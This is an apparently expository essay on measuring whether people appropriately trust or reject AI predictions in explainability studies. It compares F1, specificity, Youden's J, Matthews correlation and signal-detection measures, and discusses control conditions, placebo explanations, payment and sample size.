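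Research on spotting rare things suggests the same. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. In a separate field experiment, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells, and people missed fewer of these when half of the images they got feedback on showed cancerous cells. The tasks involved finding cells rather than AI errors, but if the pattern carries over, participants in a balanced study will catch a larger share of the AI's errors than they would at work.

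How much people adapt probably depends on what they can learn about the AI during the study. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found that an aid's reliability affected performance less when they mixed aids of different reliability at random than when each had its own session. Someone who judges eight predictions without feedback has little chance to work out that half are wrong, and may rely on what she expected of the AI beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. People told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% estimated it more accurately.

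A balanced set is therefore a reasonable way to test whether an explanation can help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Before claiming that the explanation will help in a hospital, researchers need to repeat the test with errors about as rare as they are there, and with enough predictions for participants to get used to an AI that is usually right.

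## Measures that count rejected errors and unequal costs

A good explanation should help a doctor reject an incorrect diagnosis. But the formulas for precision, recall and F1 don't include UF, the number of errors a person rejects.

F1 doesn't depend on UF, the number of incorrect diagnoses the doctor rejected. She accepted 60 correct diagnoses and 5 incorrect ones, and rejected 20 correct ones, which gives an F1 of 0.828. In the example, she also rejected 15 incorrect diagnoses. Her F1 would have been the same if the AI had made only the 5 errors she accepted, or if it had made 120 errors and she had caught 115.

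F1 responds indirectly to rejected errors when everyone in a study sees the same predictions, because each error a person rejects is one fewer that she accepts, which lowers TF. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers this defence of F1 and replies that the connection is only indirect and does not hold when TT is 0.

Even with a fixed set of predictions, a higher TT can offset a large rise in TF, leaving F1 unchanged. Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. In a trust study, this would correspond to an AI that makes 300 correct predictions and 700 wrong ones. One person accepts 195 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones, while another accepts 280 and 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769.

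### Treating errors as the positive class

F1 leaves out UF because the positive cases in the trust table are the AI's correct predictions. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch AI errors could just as reasonably treat incorrect predictions as the positive cases. UF then takes the place of TT, and the doctor's scores become

precision for errors = UF / (UF + UT) = 15 / 35 = 0.429

recall for errors = UF / (UF + TF) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

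F1 for errors = 2UF / (2UF + TF + UT) = 30 / 55 = 0.545

The same 100 decisions give an F1 of 0.828 or 0.545, depending on which class is positive. Both scores count the doctor's 25 mistakes, but the usual F1 also counts her 60 correct acceptances, while the F1 for errors counts her 15 correct rejections instead.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. A user who always trusts the AI has an F1 of 0.889, higher than the doctor's, but an F1 of 0 for errors because she never rejects one. A user who rejects everything would score 0.333 for errors, which is the baseline to beat.

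Powers noticed the problem in software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and about 90% precision for nouns. Its F1 for nouns is about 0.95, even though it never identifies "water" as a verb. He reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making programs guess this way, and that a better program could get a worse score.

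Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever each kind of mistake has serious consequences, and mention that F1 has been used to evaluate programs that classify tumours as benign or malignant. Statisticians address the problem by reporting F1 for each class, as Powers (2020) describes in *Evaluation*. For the doctor, they would report both 0.828 and 0.545. The F1 for errors should not replace the usual one, since it leaves out TT and depends even more on how often the AI is right. If the doctor kept accepting 75% of correct diagnoses and 25% of incorrect ones, her F1 for errors would be 0.75 with an AI that is right half the time and 0.23 with one that is right 95% of the time.

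### Specificity and Youden's J

Specificity is the share of incorrect predictions that a person rejects:

specificity = UF / (UF + TF) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

Specificity, or recall for errors, is the share of the AI's errors that a person rejects. It measures overtrust directly, and it does not change with the AI's accuracy as long as the person keeps rejecting the same share of errors. A user who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so researchers need to report specificity with recall for correct predictions. It can also be imprecise, because most AI systems make few errors. Someone who sees four incorrect predictions can only have a specificity of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

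Youden's J combines the two:

J = recall + specificity − 1 = 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.50

J also equals the share of correct predictions the person accepts minus the share of incorrect ones she accepts, which for the doctor is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Someone who ignores the explanation and everything else about a prediction accepts the same share of both on average, so her expected J is 0 whether she accepts all the predictions, half of them or none.

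Powers calls the same measure "informedness" and interprets it as the probability that a decision is informed rather than a guess. Suppose that in half of the cases the doctor can tell for certain whether the diagnosis is right, and that she tosses a coin for the rest. She accepts all the correct diagnoses she is sure about and half of the other correct ones, 75% in total. She also accepts 25% of the errors, all by guessing. Her J is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, which equals the share of diagnoses she could judge.

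J doesn't show which kind of mistake a person makes. Someone who overtrusts by accepting every correct prediction and half of the errors has a J of 0.50, and so does someone who undertrusts by accepting only half of the correct predictions and no errors.

The formula also gives each kind of mistake a weight. With 20 incorrect diagnoses and 80 correct ones, accepting one more incorrect diagnosis lowers J by 1/20 and rejecting one more correct diagnosis lowers it by 1/80, so accepting an error counts four times as much. If the AI were right 95% of the time, it would count 19 times as much. These ratios depend only on how often the AI is wrong, and may be unrelated to how much harm each mistake does.

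### Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether the person trusted each prediction and whether it was correct. It ranges from −1 to 1 and uses all four counts:

Matthews correlation = (TT × UF − TF × UT) / √((TT + TF)(TT + UT)(UF + TF)(UF + UT))

For the doctor, this is (60 × 15 − 5 × 20) / √(65 × 80 × 20 × 35), or 0.42.

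In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC over F1 for evaluating classifiers. In one of their invented examples, 91 of 100 people are sick, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick people and all 9 healthy people as sick. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. A person who accepted 90 of an AI's 91 correct predictions and all 9 of its errors would get the same two scores. Chicco and Jurman also find that, for any given F1, the MCC can range from about F1 − 1 to F1, so a person with an F1 of 0.828 could have an MCC as low as −0.17 or as high as 0.83.

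They also compare the scores on real gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 of them with colon cancer. The method with the highest F1 (0.87) recognised 92% of the cancer patients but only 52% of the healthy people. The method with the highest Matthews correlation had an F1 of 0.81 and recognised 85% of the cancer patients and 69% of the healthy people. Each test used only about a fifth of the 62 people, so even averaged over ten runs, the results are better evidence that F1 and the Matthews correlation can disagree than that one of these methods is better.

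The Matthews correlation is undefined for a user who trusts everything or nothing, because one of the sums under the square root is 0. Chicco and Jurman argue for setting it to 0, which is a sensible score for someone who treats every output the same.

Its more serious weakness is that it changes with the AI's accuracy. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive its relationship to J:

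Matthews correlation = J × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (*b*(1 − *b*)))

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *b* is the share of all predictions that the person trusts. The doctor's *a* is 0.80 and her *b* is 0.65, which again gives a score of 0.42. If she kept accepting 75% of correct diagnoses and 25% of incorrect ones, raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% would lower her score from 0.50 to 0.24 but raise her F1 from 0.750 to 0.851.

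The score falls because most of the diagnoses she rejects are correct when errors are rare, so a colleague learns less from her rejections. Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation to J because it is high only when the person accepts most correct predictions and rejects most incorrect ones, and when both her acceptances and her rejections are usually right. But they acknowledge that the mix of cases in a test set is often arbitrary, and say it may then be best to ignore measures that depend on it. Researchers who run trust studies usually choose how many errors to show, so J is the better measure for comparing their results. The Matthews correlation is more useful when errors are as common in the study as they will be in practice.

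### Separating discrimination from readiness to trust

People can accept more correct predictions because they have become better at recognising them or because they have become more willing to accept any prediction. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, measures the two separately, as sensitivity and response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In that setting, sensitivity is how well people detect errors, and response bias is their general tendency to report them.

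The theory assumes that how convincing a doctor finds each diagnosis, together with its explanation, could be placed on a scale. Correct diagnoses tend to be more convincing than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The theory also assumes that each group forms a normal (bell-shaped) curve on this scale, and that both curves have the same spread. The doctor accepts every diagnosis that is more convincing than some cut-off.

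Discrimination, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If an explanation makes errors look less convincing relative to correct diagnoses, the curves move apart and *d′* increases. The number *c* measures the doctor's readiness to trust. It is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to her cut-off. A negative *c* means that she accepts diagnoses readily, and a positive *c* that she is reluctant.

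We can infer where the cut-off falls on each curve from the doctor's decisions. She accepts 75% of correct diagnoses, so 75% of their curve lies above her cut-off. On a normal curve, that puts the cut-off 0.674 standard deviations below the centre. She accepts 25% of incorrect diagnoses, so the cut-off is 0.674 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. The centres are therefore 0.674 + 0.674 = 1.35 standard deviations apart, with the cut-off halfway between them.

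Statisticians write z(*p*) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. With that notation, the general formulas are

*d′* = z(recall) − z(1 − specificity) = 0.674 − (−0.674) = 1.35

*c* = −½ × (z(recall) + z(1 − specificity)) = −½ × (0.674 − 0.674) = 0

If researchers count rejecting an error as the detection, as Langer and colleagues do, *d′* stays the same but *c* changes sign. Readers therefore need to check which response a study counts as the detection.

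Suppose the hospital now tests two explanations. One is reassuring and makes every diagnosis, right or wrong, seem more convincing, which has the same effect as lowering the doctor's cut-off. The other is informative and moves the curves for right and wrong diagnoses further apart.

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 0.750 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
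| **Share of errors accepted** | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.089 |
| **F1** | 0.828 | 0.895 | 0.943 |
| ***d′*** | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| ***c*** | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

Both explanations raise F1, and they raise recall by the same amount. The reassuring explanation also takes the doctor's F1 above the 0.889 of a user who always trusts the AI, although she now accepts twice as many errors and is no better at telling them from correct diagnoses. J falls from 0.50 to 0.41 while the Matthews correlation rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44, so whether the explanation appears to have helped depends on which single-number measure is used. Together, *d′* and *c* show that her discrimination stayed the same and her readiness to trust increased.

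This conclusion depends on the assumed curves. A single yes-or-no decision per prediction cannot test them, because a model with two unknowns will always fit two rates. If the doctor is instead certain about half of the diagnoses and guesses the rest, J is the right measure of her discrimination. If she started accepting 80% of the ones she guesses, rather than 50%, she would accept 90% of correct diagnoses and 40% of errors. Her J would stay at 0.50, but her *d′* would rise from 1.35 to 1.53 even though she was no better at telling correct diagnoses from errors. Asking people how confident they are in each decision would give researchers more points on the curves and let them check the assumption.

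The measures also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite. This happens often in small studies. Someone who accepts all four correct answers and one of four incorrect ones has an infinite *d′*. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives a *d′* of 1.81. With so few decisions, the size of the correction has a large effect on the result, so researchers should report which correction they used.

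### When one mistake costs more than the other

None of these measures uses the actual harm that each mistake does. A hospital can include it by supposing that accepting an error costs *r* times as much as rejecting a correct diagnosis. The total cost of a doctor's mistakes is then

cost = *r* × TF + UT

For the doctor in the example, this cost is 5*r* + 20. A user who always trusts the AI accepts all 20 errors and rejects nothing, so that user's cost is 20*r*. The doctor's cost is lower when *r* is more than 20/15, or about 1.33. Her rejections prevented 15 accepted errors but also threw out 20 correct diagnoses, so she does better only if accepting an error is more than about 1.33 times as bad as rejecting a correct diagnosis.

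Rejecting every diagnosis costs 80, whatever *r* is. Once *r* exceeds 12, the doctor's 5 accepted errors push the total cost of the doctor's decisions above 80, so the hospital would lose less by ignoring the AI.

The same calculation can compare her with a more trusting doctor, who accepts 76 of the correct diagnoses and 15 of the incorrect ones:

| | Cost if *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 15 |
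|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor in the example** (accepts 60 correct, 5 incorrect) | 25 | 30 | 45 | 95 |
| **More trusting doctor** (accepts 76 correct, 15 incorrect) | 19 | 34 | 79 | 229 |
| **Always-trust user** | 20 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| **Person who rejects everything** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The more trusting doctor has the higher F1, 0.889 against 0.828, but she has the lower cost only while *r* is below 1.6. Her J of 0.20 and *d′* of 0.97 are both lower than the other doctor's, so she is worse at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Her cost is still lower at low values of *r* because, when errors are rare and do little harm, readiness to trust reduces cost more than discrimination does.

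Choosing *r* is difficult because few people could say whether missing pneumonia is 5 or 50 times worse than an unnecessary scan. Instead of choosing one value, researchers can report the range of *r* over which one explanation beats another. The calculation also assumes that a rejected error does no harm, but the outcome depends on the diagnosis the doctor makes instead.

### Why F1 can reward trusting a prediction that is probably wrong

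How sure a doctor should be before accepting a diagnosis depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose rejecting a correct diagnosis does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *r* units. If she thinks a diagnosis has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *r* if she accepts it and *p* if she rejects it, so she should accept it when *p* is more than *r* / (1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad and 80% if accepting a wrong diagnosis is four times as bad.

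Lipton and colleagues derived the threshold that maximises F1. It is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 50%. Accepting one more prediction that has probability *p* of being correct adds 1 to the denominator of F1, 2TT + TF + UT, and on average adds 2*p* to the numerator, 2TT. That raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so *p* must be more than half of it. The rule holds for any classifier whose probability estimates are accurate.

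Suppose an explanation lets a doctor sort 100 diagnoses into 70 clear ones, of which 66 are correct, and 30 doubtful ones, of which 14 are correct. More than half of the doubtful diagnoses are wrong.

| | TT | TF | UT | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the clear diagnoses | 66 | 4 | 14 | 0.880 |
| Accept all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.889 |

She gets a higher F1 by accepting the doubtful diagnoses too, because 47% of them are correct, which is above the threshold of 44% (half of 0.889). If doctors would accept every diagnosis without an explanation, then an explanation that led them to reject the doubtful ones would look slightly worse than no explanation in a study scored by F1. It would look better by a count of mistakes, which would fall from 20 to 18.

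F1 leads to such a low threshold, even though TF and UT have equal weight in its formula, because wrongly rejecting a correct prediction adds 1 to UT and also takes 1 from TT, while accepting an error only adds 1 to TF. A hospital would choose a threshold of 44% if accepting an error were 0.8 times as bad as rejecting a correct diagnosis. Someone who aims for the highest F1 always treats accepting an error as no worse than rejecting a correct prediction, and usually as less bad, though few hospitals would agree with that.

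The threshold also depends on the other predictions in the set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. If there are many other cases, each with a probability of 50%, the best achievable F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is half that, about 33%, so the case is rejected. If 10% is the highest probability in the set, maximising F1 means accepting the case. For a doctor, whether to trust one patient's diagnosis would then depend on which other patients were in the study.

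### When F1 is a good choice

F1 has practical advantages. Most people who work on machine learning already know it, and a single number makes it easy to rank several explanations. It is also defined for a user who always trusts the AI, unlike *d′* and the unadjusted Matthews correlation. Lipton and colleagues say reporting precision and recall separately is more informative, but accept that choosing a winner sometimes requires one number.

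F1's familiarity is not a strong reason to use it. Christen and colleagues trace F1 to a 1979 textbook on information retrieval, and found that many later papers justified using it only by saying that others in their field did, or gave no reason. They recommend it only if there is clear evidence that mistakes about one of the classes are irrelevant to the problem. Powers, who criticizes F1 more harshly, also calls it "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class.

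Some trust decisions come close to meeting that condition. A programmer whose editor suggests code cares whether the suggestions she accepts are right and whether she misses useful ones, but it makes little difference to her whether she ignored 50 bad suggestions or 500. Precision, recall and F1 describe her situation well, although she may want F0.5 if a bad line is hard to find later. Rejected errors matter more to a doctor, because each incorrect diagnosis she rejects could have led to a patient receiving the wrong treatment.

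In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) argue for matching the measure to the problem. If researchers report recall, specificity, the AI's accuracy and the number of predictions, readers with different problems can choose a measure that fits them. For example, a reader given 0.75, 0.75, 0.80 and 100 can reconstruct the doctor's counts of 60, 5, 20 and 15, then apply the value of *r* that suits her own hospital.

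## Running a study that isolates the effect of the explanation

Different causes can produce the same four counts. A doctor's F1 of 0.828 might come from a helpful explanation, from diagnoses that were easy to judge, or from skill she would have used just as well without an explanation. Researchers can't separate these causes with a formula after collecting the data, so they have to design the study to separate them.

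### The question people answer

The same belief can count as trust or distrust depending on how researchers word the question. People answer "Is this answer correct?" based on what they believe, but their answer to "Would you use it?" also depends on how bad they think a mistake would be. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right. If asked whether it is correct, she says yes. But if accepting a wrong diagnosis is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, she needs to be 80% sure before using it, so she says she would not use it.

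*Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* asked radiologists a worse question: "Do you agree with the prediction and its explanation?" If a doctor believes all 80 of an AI's correct diagnoses but thinks the box is in the wrong place on 20 of the X-rays, she answers "no" 20 times and her recall is 0.75. She appears to undertrust a quarter of the correct diagnoses, although she didn't doubt any of them. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the prediction first and then, separately, about the explanation.

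Wording also affects what people pay attention to. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether claims were true or false. Participants saw its verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two evidence documents behind the verdict. In early test sessions, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the options to "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" and limited participants to five minutes per claim. Two more people tried this version and paid more attention to the AI.

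The new wording is also a problem, because "Do more research" doesn't mean that the AI is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints the study, includes the full instructions, which told participants to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims. Someone in that job might sensibly want another source for a verdict she believes, and a two-by-two table would record her caution as undertrust. Warren and colleagues asked a follow-up question with the options "The AI is incorrect" and "More information is needed to make a decision", so their answers can be used to distinguish disbelief from caution.

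### Turning ratings into trust decisions

Some researchers ask for a rating and convert it into a yes or no afterwards. The cut-off they choose can change the scores a lot. Suppose a participant rates her trust in ten predictions from 1 to 7. She gives the eight correct ones 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3, and the two incorrect ones 5 and 2.

| Rating that counts as trust | TT | TF | UT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
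|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 6 or more | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.545 |

With a cut-off of 5, an explanation that raised all her ratings by one point would increase her F1 from 0.800 to 0.875, although she would still rank the ten predictions in the same order. It's safer to ask for a yes-or-no decision and then a confidence rating. Researchers who have only ratings should fix the cut-off before they collect the data, and report whether the result holds at nearby cut-offs.

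### Deciding which predictions were correct

Every count also depends on a reference answer, and reference answers contain mistakes. Suppose a perfect judge sees 100 diagnoses, accepts the 80 correct ones and rejects the 20 incorrect ones, but the reference labels four correct diagnoses "incorrect" and one incorrect diagnosis "correct". Her measured precision falls to 76/80, or 0.95, and her specificity to 19/23, or 0.83. Specificity falls most because errors are rare, so a few mislabelled correct diagnoses make up a large share of the apparent errors.

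*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) avoided doubtful labels by using only tweets that every annotator had classified the same way, as offensive or not offensive. This makes the scores more reliable but removes the borderline tweets, where people might have needed an explanation most.

### Feedback, payment and other ways to check

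Participants who learn after each decision whether the AI was right can work out how reliable it is, and may then rely on that knowledge rather than on the explanation. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, gave this feedback to 360 people who classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, withheld the true answers from 418 people who assessed an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over 15 cases, which is unsurprising if participants never learned which predictions were wrong.

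Giving participants feedback makes sense when users would also get it at work. A radiologist may hear about a missed tumour months later or never, so a study with instant feedback could make her look better at judging the AI than she would be in her own department. Whether or not researchers give feedback, they have to do the same with and without the explanation.

Payment matters because careful checking takes effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, reports that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer brings a large benefit. Warren and colleagues paid everyone £4.50 however well they did. Ventura and colleagues added a £1.50 bonus for the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy, which rewarded good judgement without rewarding high or low trust. None of these studies compared paid with unpaid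 judgements, so they don't show how much difference a bonus makes.

Participants also learn from the payment scheme how bad each kind of mistake is. If researchers pay the same amount for every correct trust decision, people earn most by accepting any prediction they think is more than 50% likely to be right. Scoring them by F0.5, which gives accepted errors more weight, would then penalise them for doing what the payment encouraged. The payments should weight each kind of mistake the same way the analysis does.

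Finally, researchers need to know whether people could have checked the AI without the explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Participants seem to have read the explanations instead of some of the evidence. An explanation that doesn't improve decisions when people have the evidence might still help, or mislead, people who have only the explanation. If participants can easily solve the task themselves, their trust decisions mostly measure their own knowledge.

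### Why a control condition is indispensable

A single F1 score depends on the person, the AI and the explanation together. If doctors who see boxes on X-rays as explanations score 0.83, the boxes may have helped, had no effect or done harm. To find out, researchers need comparable doctors to judge the same diagnoses without boxes. If those doctors also score 0.83, the boxes made no difference to F1, and if they score 0.88, the boxes lowered it.

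The control condition should differ from the others only in the explanation. Researchers should keep the AI's predictions, the question, the payment and the time limit the same, and assign participants to conditions at random. Ventura and colleagues had no such control. They compared five ways of introducing the AI, but every participant saw the same panel with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Their experiment can therefore measure the effect of the introduction but not of the saliency map.

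A second control, a placebo explanation, can test whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. In their own study, they therefore showed some participants the words that most influenced the classifier, some randomly chosen words, and others no highlighting. For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, self-reported trust averaged 2.6 both with the real explanation and with none, but only 2.2 with random words. Comparing only real and random highlighting would have made the real highlighting look like an improvement. Warren and colleagues used a milder placebo, a sentence that repeated the AI's verdict and certainty score.

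Researchers can also show each person some predictions with an explanation and others without. This needs fewer participants because each person's responses are compared with their own. But people may learn something from the explained predictions and use it on the rest, which would hide part of the effect. Papenmeier and colleagues kept their groups separate for a similar reason. In either design, every prediction should be shown to some people with its explanation and to others without it, so that one condition doesn't get the easier cases.

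### Testing whether the explanation helped

A useful explanation raises acceptance of correct predictions more than acceptance of incorrect ones. Statisticians call this an interaction between the explanation and the AI's correctness. This interaction distinguishes better judgement from a greater readiness to trust the AI, which would raise both rates.

Warren and colleagues published the rates needed to see this. Each participant judged four correct and four incorrect verdicts. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and the control group read the placebo sentence. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

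| | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 0.699 |
| **Verdict explanation** | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 0.706 |
| **Uncertainty explanation** | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 0.702 |

The interaction, which is the change in the difference, is −0.7 points for verdict explanations and +2.0 points for uncertainty explanations. The researchers found no significant interaction. The published p-value of 0.91 doesn't match the F statistic printed with it, which would give 0.83, but neither value is close to significant. The F1 scores are also nearly equal, though verdict explanations have the highest F1 and the smallest difference because people who read them used more of the AI's verdicts of both kinds.

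To test an interaction, researchers have to account for decisions being clustered by person. Eight decisions by one person provide less information than eight decisions by eight people, because some people accept almost everything. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then 200 decisions by 25 people, eight each, estimate the overall acceptance rate about as precisely as 118 independent decisions (200 / (1 + 7 × 0.1)).

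Decisions about the same prediction also resemble each other. If one of the four incorrect verdicts is unusually convincing, people in every group will wrongly trust it, and recruiting more participants won't make the set of verdicts more typical. Ventura and colleagues assigned each participant one of five packages of 15 cases. The choice of package explained 6.4% of the variation in people's trust in the predictions, and the way the researchers introduced the AI explained a further 5.4%. They also measured calibration, the distance between people's trust and the AI's actual performance. Packages explained 30.6% of the variation in calibration on average, and the introduction only 3.2%. Part of that difference arises because the AI's performance differed between packages, so people who gave every package the same ratings would still have been better calibrated on some than on others.

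One way to handle clusters of decisions is to resample people:

1. From each group, draw as many people at random as it contains, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the decisions of each person drawn, and calculate the difference between the groups in F1, J or another score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

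This works for any score, including F1, but the interval only covers the predictions that the study used. To generalise to new predictions, researchers can use a mixed logistic model, which estimates the odds of acceptance and lets both people and predictions vary:

log-odds of acceptance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × explanation + *b*₂ × correct + *b*₃ × explanation × correct + person + prediction

Here "explanation" is 1 if the person saw one and 0 if not, and "correct" is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if not. The coefficient *b*₁ is the explanation's effect on acceptance of incorrect predictions, and *b*₁ + *b*₃ is its effect on acceptance of correct ones. A useful explanation makes the interaction, *b*₃, positive. The last two terms allow for some people being more trusting, and some predictions more believable, than others. A fuller model also allows for differences in how well people tell correct predictions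 from incorrect ones, and in how well the explanation works for each prediction. Without these additions, the interval for *b*₃ is often too narrow.

Researchers should choose the scale for measuring the interaction in advance, because the sign of a small interaction can depend on the scale. In the earlier example, the reassuring explanation lowered J by 0.09 and left *d′* unchanged, but the interaction in log-odds was +0.13. The informative explanation gave a clear improvement on all three scales.

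### How many people a study needs

A rough calculation can use each person's J, the share of correct predictions they accepted minus the share of incorrect ones. Suppose the control group accepts 73% of correct predictions and 36% of incorrect ones, close to the rates in the fact-checking experiment, and each person judges four of each. Chance alone then gives a person's J a variance of 0.73 × 0.27 / 4 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 4, or 0.107. People also differ in ability, and if their true J has a standard deviation of 0.15, adding 0.15² brings the total variance to about 0.129.

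For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ² = 15.7 × 0.129 / δ².

| Change in J to detect | 4 correct and 4 incorrect each | 8 and 8 each | 20 and 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 50 people per group | 30 | 20 |
| **0.10** | 200 | 120 | 70 |
| **0.05** | 810 | 480 | 280 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Showing each person more predictions reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns, because differences between people remain. If everyone sees 20 predictions from an AI that is right 95% of the time, each person judges only one error, and detecting a change of 0.10 takes about 410 people per group. These figures don't include variation between predictions, so they are minimums for generalising beyond the predictions shown.

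Warren and colleagues had about 69 people in each group. They calculated their sample size for a medium-sized effect, but by the formula above they had a good chance of detecting only a change in J of about 0.17 or more. The interval around the 2-point gain from uncertainty explanations would run from roughly −10 to +14 points, so their data are compatible with no effect, moderate harm or a benefit useful to a newsroom. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, which would be enough to detect a change of about 0.11 with two groups. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, enough to detect a change of nearly 0.30.

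### Why ratings can't replace decisions

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, has two objections to the much easier method of asking people at the end how much they trust the AI. Trust scales measure the trust people perceive in themselves rather than the trust they demonstrate, and researchers usually have no way of knowing whether participants should trust the model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations for visualisations, average trust among 128 participants rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, but the ratings alone don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

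Rong and colleagues give agreement with the AI as an example of observed trust, in contrast to self-reported trust. An explanation can raise observed trust while lowering self-reported trust. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to classify 15 tweets alone and then again with a classifier's help. With the most accurate classifier, which was right 97% of the time, self-reported trust was highest without an explanation, at 3.0 compared with 2.7. But people who saw the real explanation changed a correct answer to match the classifier's error in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation.

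That contrast is based on very little data. The classifier made about one mistake per participant, and each of the nine groups had about 32 people, so the percentages represent roughly 11 people versus 2. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and ask for the measure to be validated.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues tested a larger sample. After five practice mushrooms with explanations, participants classified 20 more or handed the decision to an AI that was right 80% of the time. They won 15 points for a correct answer and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one. By the end, most reported a tendency to trust the AI, yet they had handed over only 35% of the decisions. This lowered their scores. With the 10-point penalty, the AI's decisions earned 10 points on average and participants' own decisions only 3.8, since participants were wrong 44.8% of the time.

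The researchers conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are fundamentally different. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they measured perceived trust as a rating and demonstrated trust as a share of decisions, which have no common unit, and they didn't formally test the gap. Someone can also trust an AI and still prefer to decide for herself. Participants also didn't make trust decisions in the sense used here, because they decided whether to hand over each mushroom without seeing the AI's prediction or an explanation. The AI was wrong in 19.7% of the cases they handed over, almost exactly its overall error rate, so they showed practically no ability to tell when it would be right.

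Researchers who have correlated ratings with behaviour have found a moderate link at best. Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI, measured on a scale that Sun's thesis calls "subjective reliance", and how often they followed its advice. That would leave about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The figure is also doubtful, because the paper reports negative correlations within all three groups, between −0.17 and −0.35. The groups had almost the same average trust and followed the AI about equally often, so their correlations can't combine into 0.425, even with the signs reversed. None of these correlations is safe to rely on until the paper is corrected or the data are reanalysed.

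People also may not distinguish between the things questionnaires ask about. In the skin-lesion study, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The trust and trustworthiness ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so Ventura and colleagues merged them. Each also correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.87 or more. Answering three similar questions about the same case may have made the answers more alike. The study didn't record whether participants would accept or reject each prediction, so it can't show whether any of the ratings would have predicted that decision.

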